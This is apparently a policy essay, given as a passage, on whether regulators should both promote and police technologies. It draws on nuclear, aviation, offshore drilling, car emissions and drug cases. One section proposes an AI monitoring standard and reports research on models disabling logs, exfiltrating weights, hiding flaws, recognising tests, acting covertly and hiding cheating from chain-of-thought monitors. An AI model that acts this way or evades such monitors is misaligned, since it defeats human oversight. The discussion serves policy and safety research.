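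The AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. It then issued interim rules before its task force had finished work. When the news came out, the AEC had to hold hearings, which lasted 135 days and revealed that its experts disagreed.

### What the dual mandate explains

The dual mandate led fairly directly to the Detroit permit and the diversion of research money. In both cases, people responsible for promotion overruled advice from people responsible for safety. The AEC had a similar motive for its secrecy about the cooling tests, since it feared delays to licences and a loss of support for its breeder reactor.

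Other failures occurred because staffing did not keep up with the workload. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so applicants waited longer and inspectors had less time. A separate agency would have faced the same increase in applications, perhaps with fewer experts.

In 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that the agency's radiation limits would allow 17,000 extra cancers a year if every American received the permitted dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought these estimates were far too high, because people who didn't live beside a reactor could not receive that dose, and most plants released less than 3% of what the rules allowed. The AEC had taken its limits from an independent committee of radiation experts. The dispute came mostly from uncertainty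 about the effects of small doses, which would have troubled any regulator, but the AEC's reputation made its answer less believable. In 1971 it proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold, and many critics doubted that it would enforce the change.

The AEC's role as a promoter was only one cause of the controversy over hot water. Reactors warmed the rivers that cooled them, which could harm fish, but the AEC said it had legal power only over radiation, and the courts agreed. A regulator with a narrow mandate to guard against harm would have said the same. But the AEC also opposed bills that would have let it regulate heat unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. In doing so, it was protecting the nuclear industry from a competitor.

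Even where the dual mandate was to blame, some of the pressure came from members of Congress, who wanted reactors quickly and would have pushed a separate regulator too.

### The regulator on its own

*Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that nuclear power's supporters and critics eventually agreed to separate promotion from regulation. They wanted different things from the split. Critics hoped for a regulator that would be tougher on the industry, while Nixon, facing an oil embargo, had asked for one that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975. A new research agency inherited the old agency's other work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

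The law gave the NRC a research office, which partly met the old worry that a separate regulator would lose touch with the technology. Most of the agency's staff and habits came from the AEC. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped. According to Walker and Wellock, similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. Four years after regulation was separated from promotion, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

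The NRC became much stricter after the accident, but it never entirely stopped worrying about the industry's finances. In 2001, its staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense. No law told officials to promote the company, but they knew what a shutdown would cost it and were less sure about the cracks.

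### Did the NRC stop nuclear construction?

Many supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that the NRC, a regulator responsible only for safety, stifled the industry. The timing seems to support them. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975, the NRC's first year. They cancelled more than 100 orders and, after 1978, placed no new ones for roughly three decades.

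Utilities had another reason to stop ordering reactors in 1975. Demand for electricity had been doubling about every ten years, and they had ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil crisis, demand stalled and borrowing became expensive. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) identified slower growth in demand as a leading cause, along with financial difficulties and regulatory changes. In this period utilities also cancelled coal plants, which the NRC did not regulate.

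The NRC also kept approving plants. Walker and Wellock report that it paused licensing after Three Mile Island but then granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the following nine years. For decades the commission approved almost no reactors that companies had proposed after it opened, but companies proposed hardly any for most of that time. Critics sometimes omit this context and say that it approved no new reactor for decades.

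The complaint is stronger when it is about cost. The analyst Charles Komanoff estimated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of building a reactor rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for a coal plant. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to tighter safety requirements. After Three Mile Island, companies had to alter half-built plants, which was very expensive.

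But construction costs had begun rising under the AEC. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that costs were already climbing for American reactors whose construction started in the late 1960s. The rule that the NRC's pro-nuclear critics dislike most, which requires plants to keep radiation as low as they reasonably can instead of just below a limit, also dates from the AEC. Removing the promotional duty therefore can't have started the rise in costs, though it may have made the rise harder to reverse.

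*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. These categories overlap somewhat, since a safety rule can also create more work for supervisors, but the findings still make it hard to blame regulation for the whole increase in costs.

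In a more recent case, the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, about four years after the company applied. The reactors then took more than a decade to finish and cost over $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, after problems with an incomplete design and the bankruptcy of the main contractor. The evidence supports the view that safety regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, but not that a safety-only regulator was the main reason companies stopped ordering them.

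### Putting some promotion back

Congress nevertheless came to believe that the NRC had become too cautious. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform it, including what they call its "near-death experience" in the 1990s, when Pete Domenici, a powerful senator, threatened deep cuts to its budget. The NRC responded by streamlining its oversight. Politicians can evidently change how a safety-only regulator behaves without amending its mandate.

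The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a statement that includes "enabling" the safe and secure use of nuclear technology.

This stops short of a dual mandate because the NRC doesn't have to ensure that anyone builds a reactor, and a rule can be necessary even if it is expensive. But the AEC's regulators were also told to protect the public without burdening industry unnecessarily, which the NRC itself calls a difficult goal. Much depends on who decides what is necessary and how much the official in charge fears being blamed for delay.

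President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, the order also told the commission to rewrite its regulations wholesale, with final rules due within 18 months. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes the purpose as faster, more efficient and more consistent licensing. The order also reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the group that had objected to the Detroit reactor, to the minimum the law requires.

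In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had dismissed a sitting member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The remaining commissioners have no legal duty to promote nuclear power, but they now know they could be dismissed for slowing it down.

Another order from the same day lets the Department of Energy approve some test reactors outside its own laboratories and sets a goal of starting three by July 2026. The department inherited the AEC's role of promoting nuclear power, so one agency again handles both promotion and safety approval for these reactors.

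### Aircraft and oil wells

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as his model for AI testing, had a duty from 1958 to both promote aviation and regulate its safety. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been too lenient with a fast-growing airline. Congress removed much of the FAA's duty to promote aviation that autumn, but the legislators who negotiated the final text said they were addressing public perceptions and didn't mean to change how the FAA worked. By law, the agency must still consider encouraging civil aeronautics.

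Two decades later, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, pilots who had never heard of the software had to counteract it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had long delegated such checks because it lacked the staff and expertise to do them all, and Congress had repeatedly encouraged it to delegate more. The House transportation committee's investigation (2020) found that Boeing withheld important information about the software, and that FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The FAA let the plane keep flying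 while Boeing worked on a repair.

Dependence on Boeing explains more than the old promotional duty does, though that duty might have left a culture behind, as it did at the NRC. A regulator that can't understand a product without the manufacturer's help will struggle to overrule the manufacturer, whatever its statutory duties. The consultants foresaw this problem in 1946, and it is serious for AI because the companies know far more than any government about their newest models.

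The Minerals Management Service had a more direct conflict. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and enforced safety rules on their rigs. That share exceeded $10 billion in good years, so any delay to drilling cost the Treasury as well as the industry. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

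The presidential commission on the disaster concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had been at odds with safety at the Service since its creation. It also found that the Service's budget and training had fallen far behind as companies drilled in deeper water. The crew had misread a crucial pressure test shortly before the blowout, and the Service had no rule for conducting it. An understaffed agency with no interest in revenue might also have lacked such a rule. But the conflict over revenue and the understaffing are connected, because a government that values an agency mainly for the money it brings in has little reason to pay for more inspectors.

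By October 2011, the Interior Department had split the Service into three separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The split removed the conflict over revenue, but the bureau still had to hire good engineers at government salaries.

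### Splits that follow a scandal

Agencies usually lose a dual mandate after something has gone badly wrong. These cases are a poor basis for general conclusions because an agency that did both jobs well would be less likely to attract an inquiry or historians' attention.

Comparing accidents before and after a split doesn't help much either. Disasters are rare, so several quiet years would probably follow one even if nobody reformed anything. A disaster also brings new rules, more money and frightened managers at about the same time as the split. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, for example, Britain moved offshore safety to a separate agency, but it also began requiring companies to make a detailed safety case for each installation. It is difficult to say which change did more for safety.

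Norway is a more useful comparison because it separated offshore safety regulation from the management of its oil resources in 2004 without a disaster forcing it to. But its regulator already had a good reputation, so there was little room for dramatic improvement.

Records of particular decisions are more informative than accident figures. Vance explained why he voted for the Detroit permit, and the AEC's budgets show where the safety money went. These records establish that a dual mandate can make a regulator less careful, but not how often it does. The 737 MAX and Davis-Besse are equally good evidence that a regulator without a promotional duty can make similar mistakes.

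All of these agencies promoted an industry's growth. A regulator can direct how a technology develops without doing that, so they are weaker evidence about directive mandates in general. But an AI regulator with no industry to promote could still become attached to its own choices. The AEC took money from reactor safety research to fund the breeder, a design it had decided the country needed. A regulator that favoured one kind of AI would have a similar reason not to examine that kind's faults too closely.

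## Can safety rules alone change what gets invented?

The Atomic Energy Commission could favour one kind of reactor because it had research money to spend. A regulator that only guards against harm has no such money and can't choose a company's projects. Its rules can still change what companies invent, because companies look for cheaper ways to meet them and drop products that can't. The effect depends largely on how officials write the rules.

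A **design standard** tells a company which device or method to use, while a **performance standard** limits the result and leaves the method to the company. To reduce car pollution, for example, a regulator could require a particular filter on every exhaust pipe or limit the grams of carbon monoxide a car may emit per mile. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) explains that firms have little reason to improve on a device the law already requires. Under a performance standard, a firm that finds a cheaper method keeps the savings. But if officials base the limit on what one prototype can do, they may in effect require every firm to copy it.

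Design standards can also keep a worse technology in place. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of nuclear power. Engineers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for proven ones, and safety rules increasingly suited those. Light-water reactors came to dominate, although experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. Safety rules weren't the only reason, since the US Navy had already chosen light water for its submarines. Bryan and Teodoridis worry that a cap on the size of AI models could do similar damage, because there is some evidence that more complex models are easier to control and understand.

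A **technology-forcing standard** is a safety or pollution limit that existing technology cannot meet. Regulators set it so that firms must invent a way to comply. Their only aim may be to prevent harm, but they have to predict what engineers will be able to invent.

### Ninety per cent by 1975

In the 1960s, American law tied limits on car pollution to what was already feasible, and progress was slow. The Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by the 1976 model year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the 1975 targets into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile.

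Congress didn't require a particular device, and it hoped the industry would study new types of engine. It let the EPA postpone the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith and the technology still wasn't available. Five companies asked for the extra year in 1972, but the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused.

Ruckelshaus had little evidence that the companies could meet the limits. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met them, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars had to comply. He adjusted the results for fuel, wear and other factors, and predicted that the companies could probably meet the limits. For General Motors, his staff took results from cars with no catalytic converter and calculated how they would perform with a converter tested mostly on Ford's cars.

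The carmakers sued. In the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the EPA could rely on reasonable predictions as well as existing technology. The judges then compared the two mistakes it might make:

- If the EPA granted a delay that companies didn't need, the air would be somewhat dirtier. The National Academy of Sciences expected the effect to be small, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones.
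- If it refused a delay that they did need, the government would have to shut down much of the industry or relax the limits at the last minute. Relaxing them would punish the company that had done best, apparently Ford, since its cleaner cars would probably drive worse than its rivals'.

The second mistake looked much more expensive, so the court sent the decision back, but it did not order the suspension. According to LexPlug's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the case established that an agency in this position must give a reasoned explanation of why its prediction method is reliable.

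In April 1973, the EPA allowed the extra year but set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with stricter ones for California. The interim limits were still tight enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. In a converter, metals such as platinum help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins these metals, so the EPA also required unleaded petrol for cars with converters. According to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, this requirement began the removal of lead from American petrol.

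Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter by designing an engine that burned its fuel more completely. The American companies had billions of dollars invested in conventional engines and mostly kept them, adding converters to clean up the exhaust. A performance standard let both approaches compete, but it didn't produce the broad search for new engines that Congress had wanted.

Congress later moved the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides. By 1981 carmakers were using three-way converters, which cut all three pollutants but need a precise mixture of air and fuel. Controlling that mixture required sensors and electronics, and Equitable Growth (2016) traces computer-controlled engines to the emissions rules. The law therefore forced much invention, although most of the original deadlines slipped by five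 years or more.

### Why converters came before airbags

The same carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule at about the same time. The Department of Transportation wanted cars to protect people in a crash without their having to fasten anything, which in practice meant airbags. The deadline for front seats was July 1973, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the difference to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules, not to the cost or complexity of the devices. In an earlier version of the argument, they pointed out that the transportation agency could postpone its own standard, so carmakers had good reason to keep lobbying it. The EPA could grant only a one-year delay without an act of Congress, which made its threat of enforcement more credible. However, according to *Regulator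 credibility*, they suggested that while General Motors and Ford invested heavily, Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the law.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this explanation assumes the carmakers had suitable technology in time for both deadlines. A company can start selling a device long before it and its suppliers have made the device work well. The objection is reasonable, and two cases are too few to settle the matter. The economist Steven Puller finds that competition can encourage invention even when a regulator can't commit to a rule in advance, because a company may develop a cleaner product hoping the regulator will then tighten the standard and raise its rivals' costs.

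Credible rules can't make up for a lack of promising technology. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart 2018) reviews successful and unsuccessful cases of regulation. California required zero-emission cars in 1990 but had to retreat when carmakers couldn't build them at a reasonable price. By contrast, equipment to remove sulphur from power-plant smoke was far cheaper than the industry had predicted, partly because the EPA helped pay for pilot plants. So one of the successes of technology forcing also involved public support for chosen lines of work.

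### The drugs that companies did not launch

Safety rules can also reduce invention. Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within 180 days that the company had not adequately shown it was safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept it off the American market under the old law, but the scandal helped Congress pass the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

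In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs the law had kept off the market. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before. Companies had launched about 40 a year before the law and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. But launches might have fallen anyway, so he also had to estimate how many there would have been without the law.

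He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors. Each year companies close part of the gap between that number and the drugs they already have:

*new drugs = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already available)*

Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated *k* at about two-thirds. He then put the later figures for prescriptions and doctors into the formula, which predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The shortfall was about 25 a year, or roughly 200 over eight years, and he attributed all of it to the amendments.

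The main criticism is that this method counts the effects of anything missing from the formula as effects of the law. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law, and chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries. Drug launches had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's formula tracks that drop and predicts a recovery, but it is based on only 15 years of data.

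Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain, which didn't have the new law. The ratio of American to British launches fell to 46% of its earlier level. His formula implied a larger effect, with actual launches at 34% of the predicted number over a similar period. He argued that British companies also gave up on drugs they couldn't profitably sell in America, which would make the comparison understate the damage. The law probably prevented a substantial number of launches, but the exact figure is much less certain than it looks.

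Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more from missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, but that figure leaves out any lives the rules saved by keeping dangerous drugs off the market, which he treated in a separate study. Still, the waste on useless drugs was real, since the FDA classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective after an expert review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962.

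The rules also affected who developed new drugs. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that as costs and risks rose, drug innovation shifted towards large multinational companies. AI rules could have the same effect if only the biggest developers can afford the tests.

Drug companies could also avoid the cost more easily than carmakers could. A drug company could launch fewer drugs and keep selling its old ones, but a carmaker had to sell new cars to stay in business, and every new car had to meet the limit. Hart notes that exempting existing products from a new rule can slow innovation for this reason. An AI law that covered only new models might therefore encourage companies to keep selling older, less safe ones.

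### Cleaner coal or less coal?

A regulator could instead try to decide which technology should grow. In the United States, it would probably need much clearer permission from Congress to do that than to set a limit each product can meet. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about coal.

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds adequately demonstrated. The agency had traditionally based these limits on ways a plant could run more cleanly, such as burning its fuel more efficiently or treating its smoke. In 2015, the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan also based them on moving electricity production from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar power. The owner of a coal plant could comply by producing less electricity, building cleaner plants or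 buying emission credits from others. The EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

The resulting limits for existing coal plants were stricter than those the EPA set for new ones, so owners couldn't meet them just by improving their equipment. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the EPA lacked the authority to set such limits. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of such economic and political importance. Congress had considered and rejected similar schemes for trading emissions, and he doubted that it had left the country's mix of energy sources to an agency with no special expertise in energy policy.

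Any expensive rule for coal plants will shift some production to gas. Roberts accepted that a rule might cause "an incidental loss of coal's market share", but saw an obvious difference between that and deciding what the share should be, then making plants reach it. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that "system" is a broad word, and that Congress uses such words so agencies can deal with problems it can't foresee. She also noted that the industry had met the plan's overall target without the plan, by making the same kinds of shift.

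The ruling limits agencies rather than Congress, much as the Kreuzberg judgment limited the Berlin police but left the legislature free to protect the view. The table applies the distinction to cars, coal and AI.

| | Design standard | Performance standard | Choosing the mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | Fit a catalytic converter. | Emit at most 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. | Make a third of new cars electric. |
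| Power plants | Install a particular smoke filter. | Stay below a pollution limit that the plant itself can meet. | Cut coal to 27% of electricity. |
| AI | Make the model write out its reasoning. | Make at least 90% of named dangerous actions detectable. | Give half of all computing power to medical AI. |

An American AI regulator with a general duty to reduce catastrophic risks would have a much better chance of defending the performance standard in court than the order about medical AI.

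### A detection rule for AI

Suppose Congress names three dangerous actions by an AI system: switching off its activity log, copying its weights to an outside computer, and hiding a flaw in software it writes for a customer. A developer may release a model only if a monitoring system catches at least 90% of these actions in tests and raises false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary actions. The rule doesn't specify how the model should work.

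Suppose two companies build models of similar ability. One model writes out its reasoning in ordinary English before it acts. The other reasons through internal numbers that nobody can read, which makes it faster.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one AI model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. If the same figures held for the three dangerous actions, the readable model would meet the 90% limit and the faster one would not. Investors would then have a strong reason to fund readable designs.

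The rule might favour smaller models too. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall. Companies with cheap computing would therefore find it easier to comply.

This is still a safeguard by both the aim test and the path test. It prevents named harms, and the company with the faster model could return to the market if it invented a way to read those internal numbers. A rule that every model must reason in English would remove the incentive to invent one. Hassabis's proposal to test for human-readable output is closer to that kind of rule.

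### What inspectors would have to measure

The carbon monoxide limit relied on a defined gas, a standard driving test and instruments that gave much the same reading in any laboratory. The detection rule would need equivalents. For example, inspectors would have to agree on what counts as hiding a flaw and know about the actions the monitor missed as well as those it caught.

They could do this by staging dangerous actions themselves. If a monitor catches all *n* staged actions, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3/*n* of actions like those. Showing that it catches at least 90% would therefore take about 30 successful tests, while showing 99.9% would take about 3,000. Even the 1% false-alarm rate could be a burden, since a company whose models took a million ordinary actions a day might have to investigate nearly 10,000 alarms daily.

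The calculation works only if models behave in tests as they do in real use. Volkswagen cheated emissions tests by programming diesel cars to recognise a test and run cleanly until it ended. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

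A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. They reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when the model is not being tested.

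The problem continued in 2026. According to Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo examined an early version of the model, but it mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warned that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

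Readable reasoning is not a complete answer either, because a model may leave out what influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that when a hint added to a question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A model can use such a hint without writing out any reasoning, and it may have to write more when it plans something complicated. But Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer under pressure to pass the detection test might train its model the same way, even by accident, which would raise the test score while making the model's real behaviour harder to see.

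A regulator could try to prevent this by forbidding developers to train models against the monitor. That would add a rule about training methods to a standard that had covered only performance. If inspectors still couldn't trust the test, they might require readable reasoning, because they can at least check whether a model has it. A regulator meant only to guard against harm would then be pushed towards choosing designs because it couldn't measure performance well.

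The EPA also began with too little information. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing their emissions research, and that the agency's hearings between 1972 and 1975 helped establish what was feasible. An AI regulator could likewise make developers hand over test results and let outsiders repeat the tests. For now, it could enforce a detection limit for a short list of staged actions, but a pass would be weak evidence about a model that recognized the test.

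## What is the case for confining a regulator to safeguards?

A regulator that struggles to measure an AI model's dangers would probably find it even harder to judge which kinds of AI a country needs. Supporters of limiting regulators to safeguards add that officials given both tasks may neglect one, and that wide powers attract lobbyists and tempt politicians.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that light-touch regulation can address the core concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. But a regulator with a narrow mandate could still impose strict rules.

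### What officials can know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people. A shipper, for example, knows which boats are about to sail half-empty. No planner could collect all such facts before they went out of date. Prices partly solve this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

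An official deciding how much computing power should go to medical AI would face Hayek's problem. She would need to know what every hospital and laboratory could do with it, and what everyone else would give up.

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that a government could ban certain poisons or require precautions in their use without destroying competition. Officials mainly need to know what a poison does to people to restrict it, but they would have to know about all its uses and substitutes to decide how much of it the country should make.

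The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a related argument about research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They do best when they work in sight of each other and respond whenever somebody places a piece. They would get almost nowhere if each took a share of the pieces home, and a leader couldn't plan the work because nobody can foresee which piece will fit next. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate like the puzzle solvers by publishing their work, and that central direction would bring their cooperation close to a standstill.

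Polanyi also recalled that in January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Seven months later, the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Polanyi used the story to argue that nobody in 1905 could have steered Einstein towards a useful result. But by 1945 the managers of the secret government programme that built the bomb already knew of this use.

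Brian Williamson applies a similar caution to AI in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute. He writes that regulators dealt with particular problems of steam power, such as railway safety, rather than trying to control the technology in general, and that nobody could have predicted many of those problems. He wants laws against specific harms that apply whether a person or a machine causes them, because rules that burden only AI could discourage people from using it where it is safer. Waiting for problems to appear can be deadly, though. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote safety rules for boilers themselves, regardless of what factories used them to make.

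The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, had already given the best reply to Hayek and Polanyi in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He argued that science was never as free as its defenders imagined, since companies paid for research that promised profits and governments paid for research on weapons. He thought planning would let society set its priorities openly, and he wanted scientists to do much of it. His argument applies well to AI, where a few companies and their investors already decide what to build.

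Bernal's favourite example was the Soviet Union, where planning went disastrously wrong in biology. The government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and some of his opponents died in prison. Bernal defended him. Wartime work on radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb supports Bernal much better. The planners knew roughly what they wanted, and scientists had already made the basic discoveries.

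So the knowledge argument is strong against a regulator that tries to pick the best approach to AI years in advance, and weaker against a programme with a definite goal, such as a vaccine for a known virus. Safeguards also depend on knowledge that companies hold, such as test results, but an official can order a company to hand those over, which she can't do with ideas that nobody has had yet.

### An official with two jobs

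The Atomic Energy Commission had two jobs and sometimes neglected safety. Economists have modeled how this can happen even when officials are honest and hard-working.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employer who can't observe how an employee divides her effort between tasks and sees only imperfect measures of the results. In a simple version with two tasks, the employer pays her by a formula:

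*pay = salary + a × measured result of task 1 + b × measured result of task 2*

Effort she spends on one task makes it harder to spend effort on the other. If the employer raises *a*, she does more of the first task and usually less of the second, even if the second matters more. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

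Now suppose that an official has 40 hours a week to divide between promoting AI and checking its safety. If she spends *p* hours on promotion and *s* hours on safety, the benefit to the public is

*10√p + 10√s*.

The square roots mean that each additional hour on a task helps less than the one before. The public does best if she spends 20 hours on each.

But Congress can count new data centres more easily than accidents that didn't happen. Suppose it notices all the benefits of promotion but only half the benefits of safety, and rewards her with praise and bigger budgets for what it notices. She then does best for herself by maximising 10√*p* + 5√*s*. At her best split, the ratio of promotion hours to safety hours is the square of the ratio of the rewards, (10/5)² = 4, so she spends 32 hours on promotion and 8 on safety. If Congress becomes impatient and doubles the reward for promotion,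 the ratio of hours rises to 16.

| What Congress rewards | Hours on promotion | Hours on safety | Benefit to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the benefits of both tasks | 20 | 20 | 89 |
| All of promotion, half of safety | 32 | 8 | 85 |
| The same, with double the reward for promotion | 37.6 | 2.4 | 77 |

The official works 40 hours in every row, but the public is worst off when Congress pushes hardest for results it can see. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary when an important task is hard to measure. Another solution is to give the tasks to different people. If one official worked 20 hours on promotion and another worked 20 hours on safety, Congress could reward promotion as much as it liked without reducing the time spent on safety.

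How an official divides her time between safety and development depends on which task's results are easier to see. Disasters are highly visible, and a drug regulator is more likely to be blamed for a medicine that kills people than for one that never reached them. An official who fears that blame might spend nearly all her time on safety. Giving the two jobs to different officials wouldn't fix this, because the safety official would still have little reason to care about medicines that never reach patients.

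A stronger reply is that working on a technology teaches people how to make it safe. The consultants who wanted an international atomic authority in 1946 thought inspectors would fall behind if they did no research of their own. To include this in the model, suppose that every four hours of promotion also teach the official as much about safety as one hour of safety work would. In the second row of the table, she would then spend all 40 hours on promotion, but she would achieve 10 hours' worth of safety instead of 8.

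I made up the rate of one hour in four to illustrate the reply. Nobody knows the real rate, which probably varies with the work.

Officials may learn a great deal about a model's dangers by running experiments on it, but they would learn very little about them by finding sites for data centres. A safety regulator could also run those experiments without being judged by the industry's growth.

### Who gains from influencing the regulator?

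In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or support prices. Companies want these favours and can offer politicians votes and money in return.

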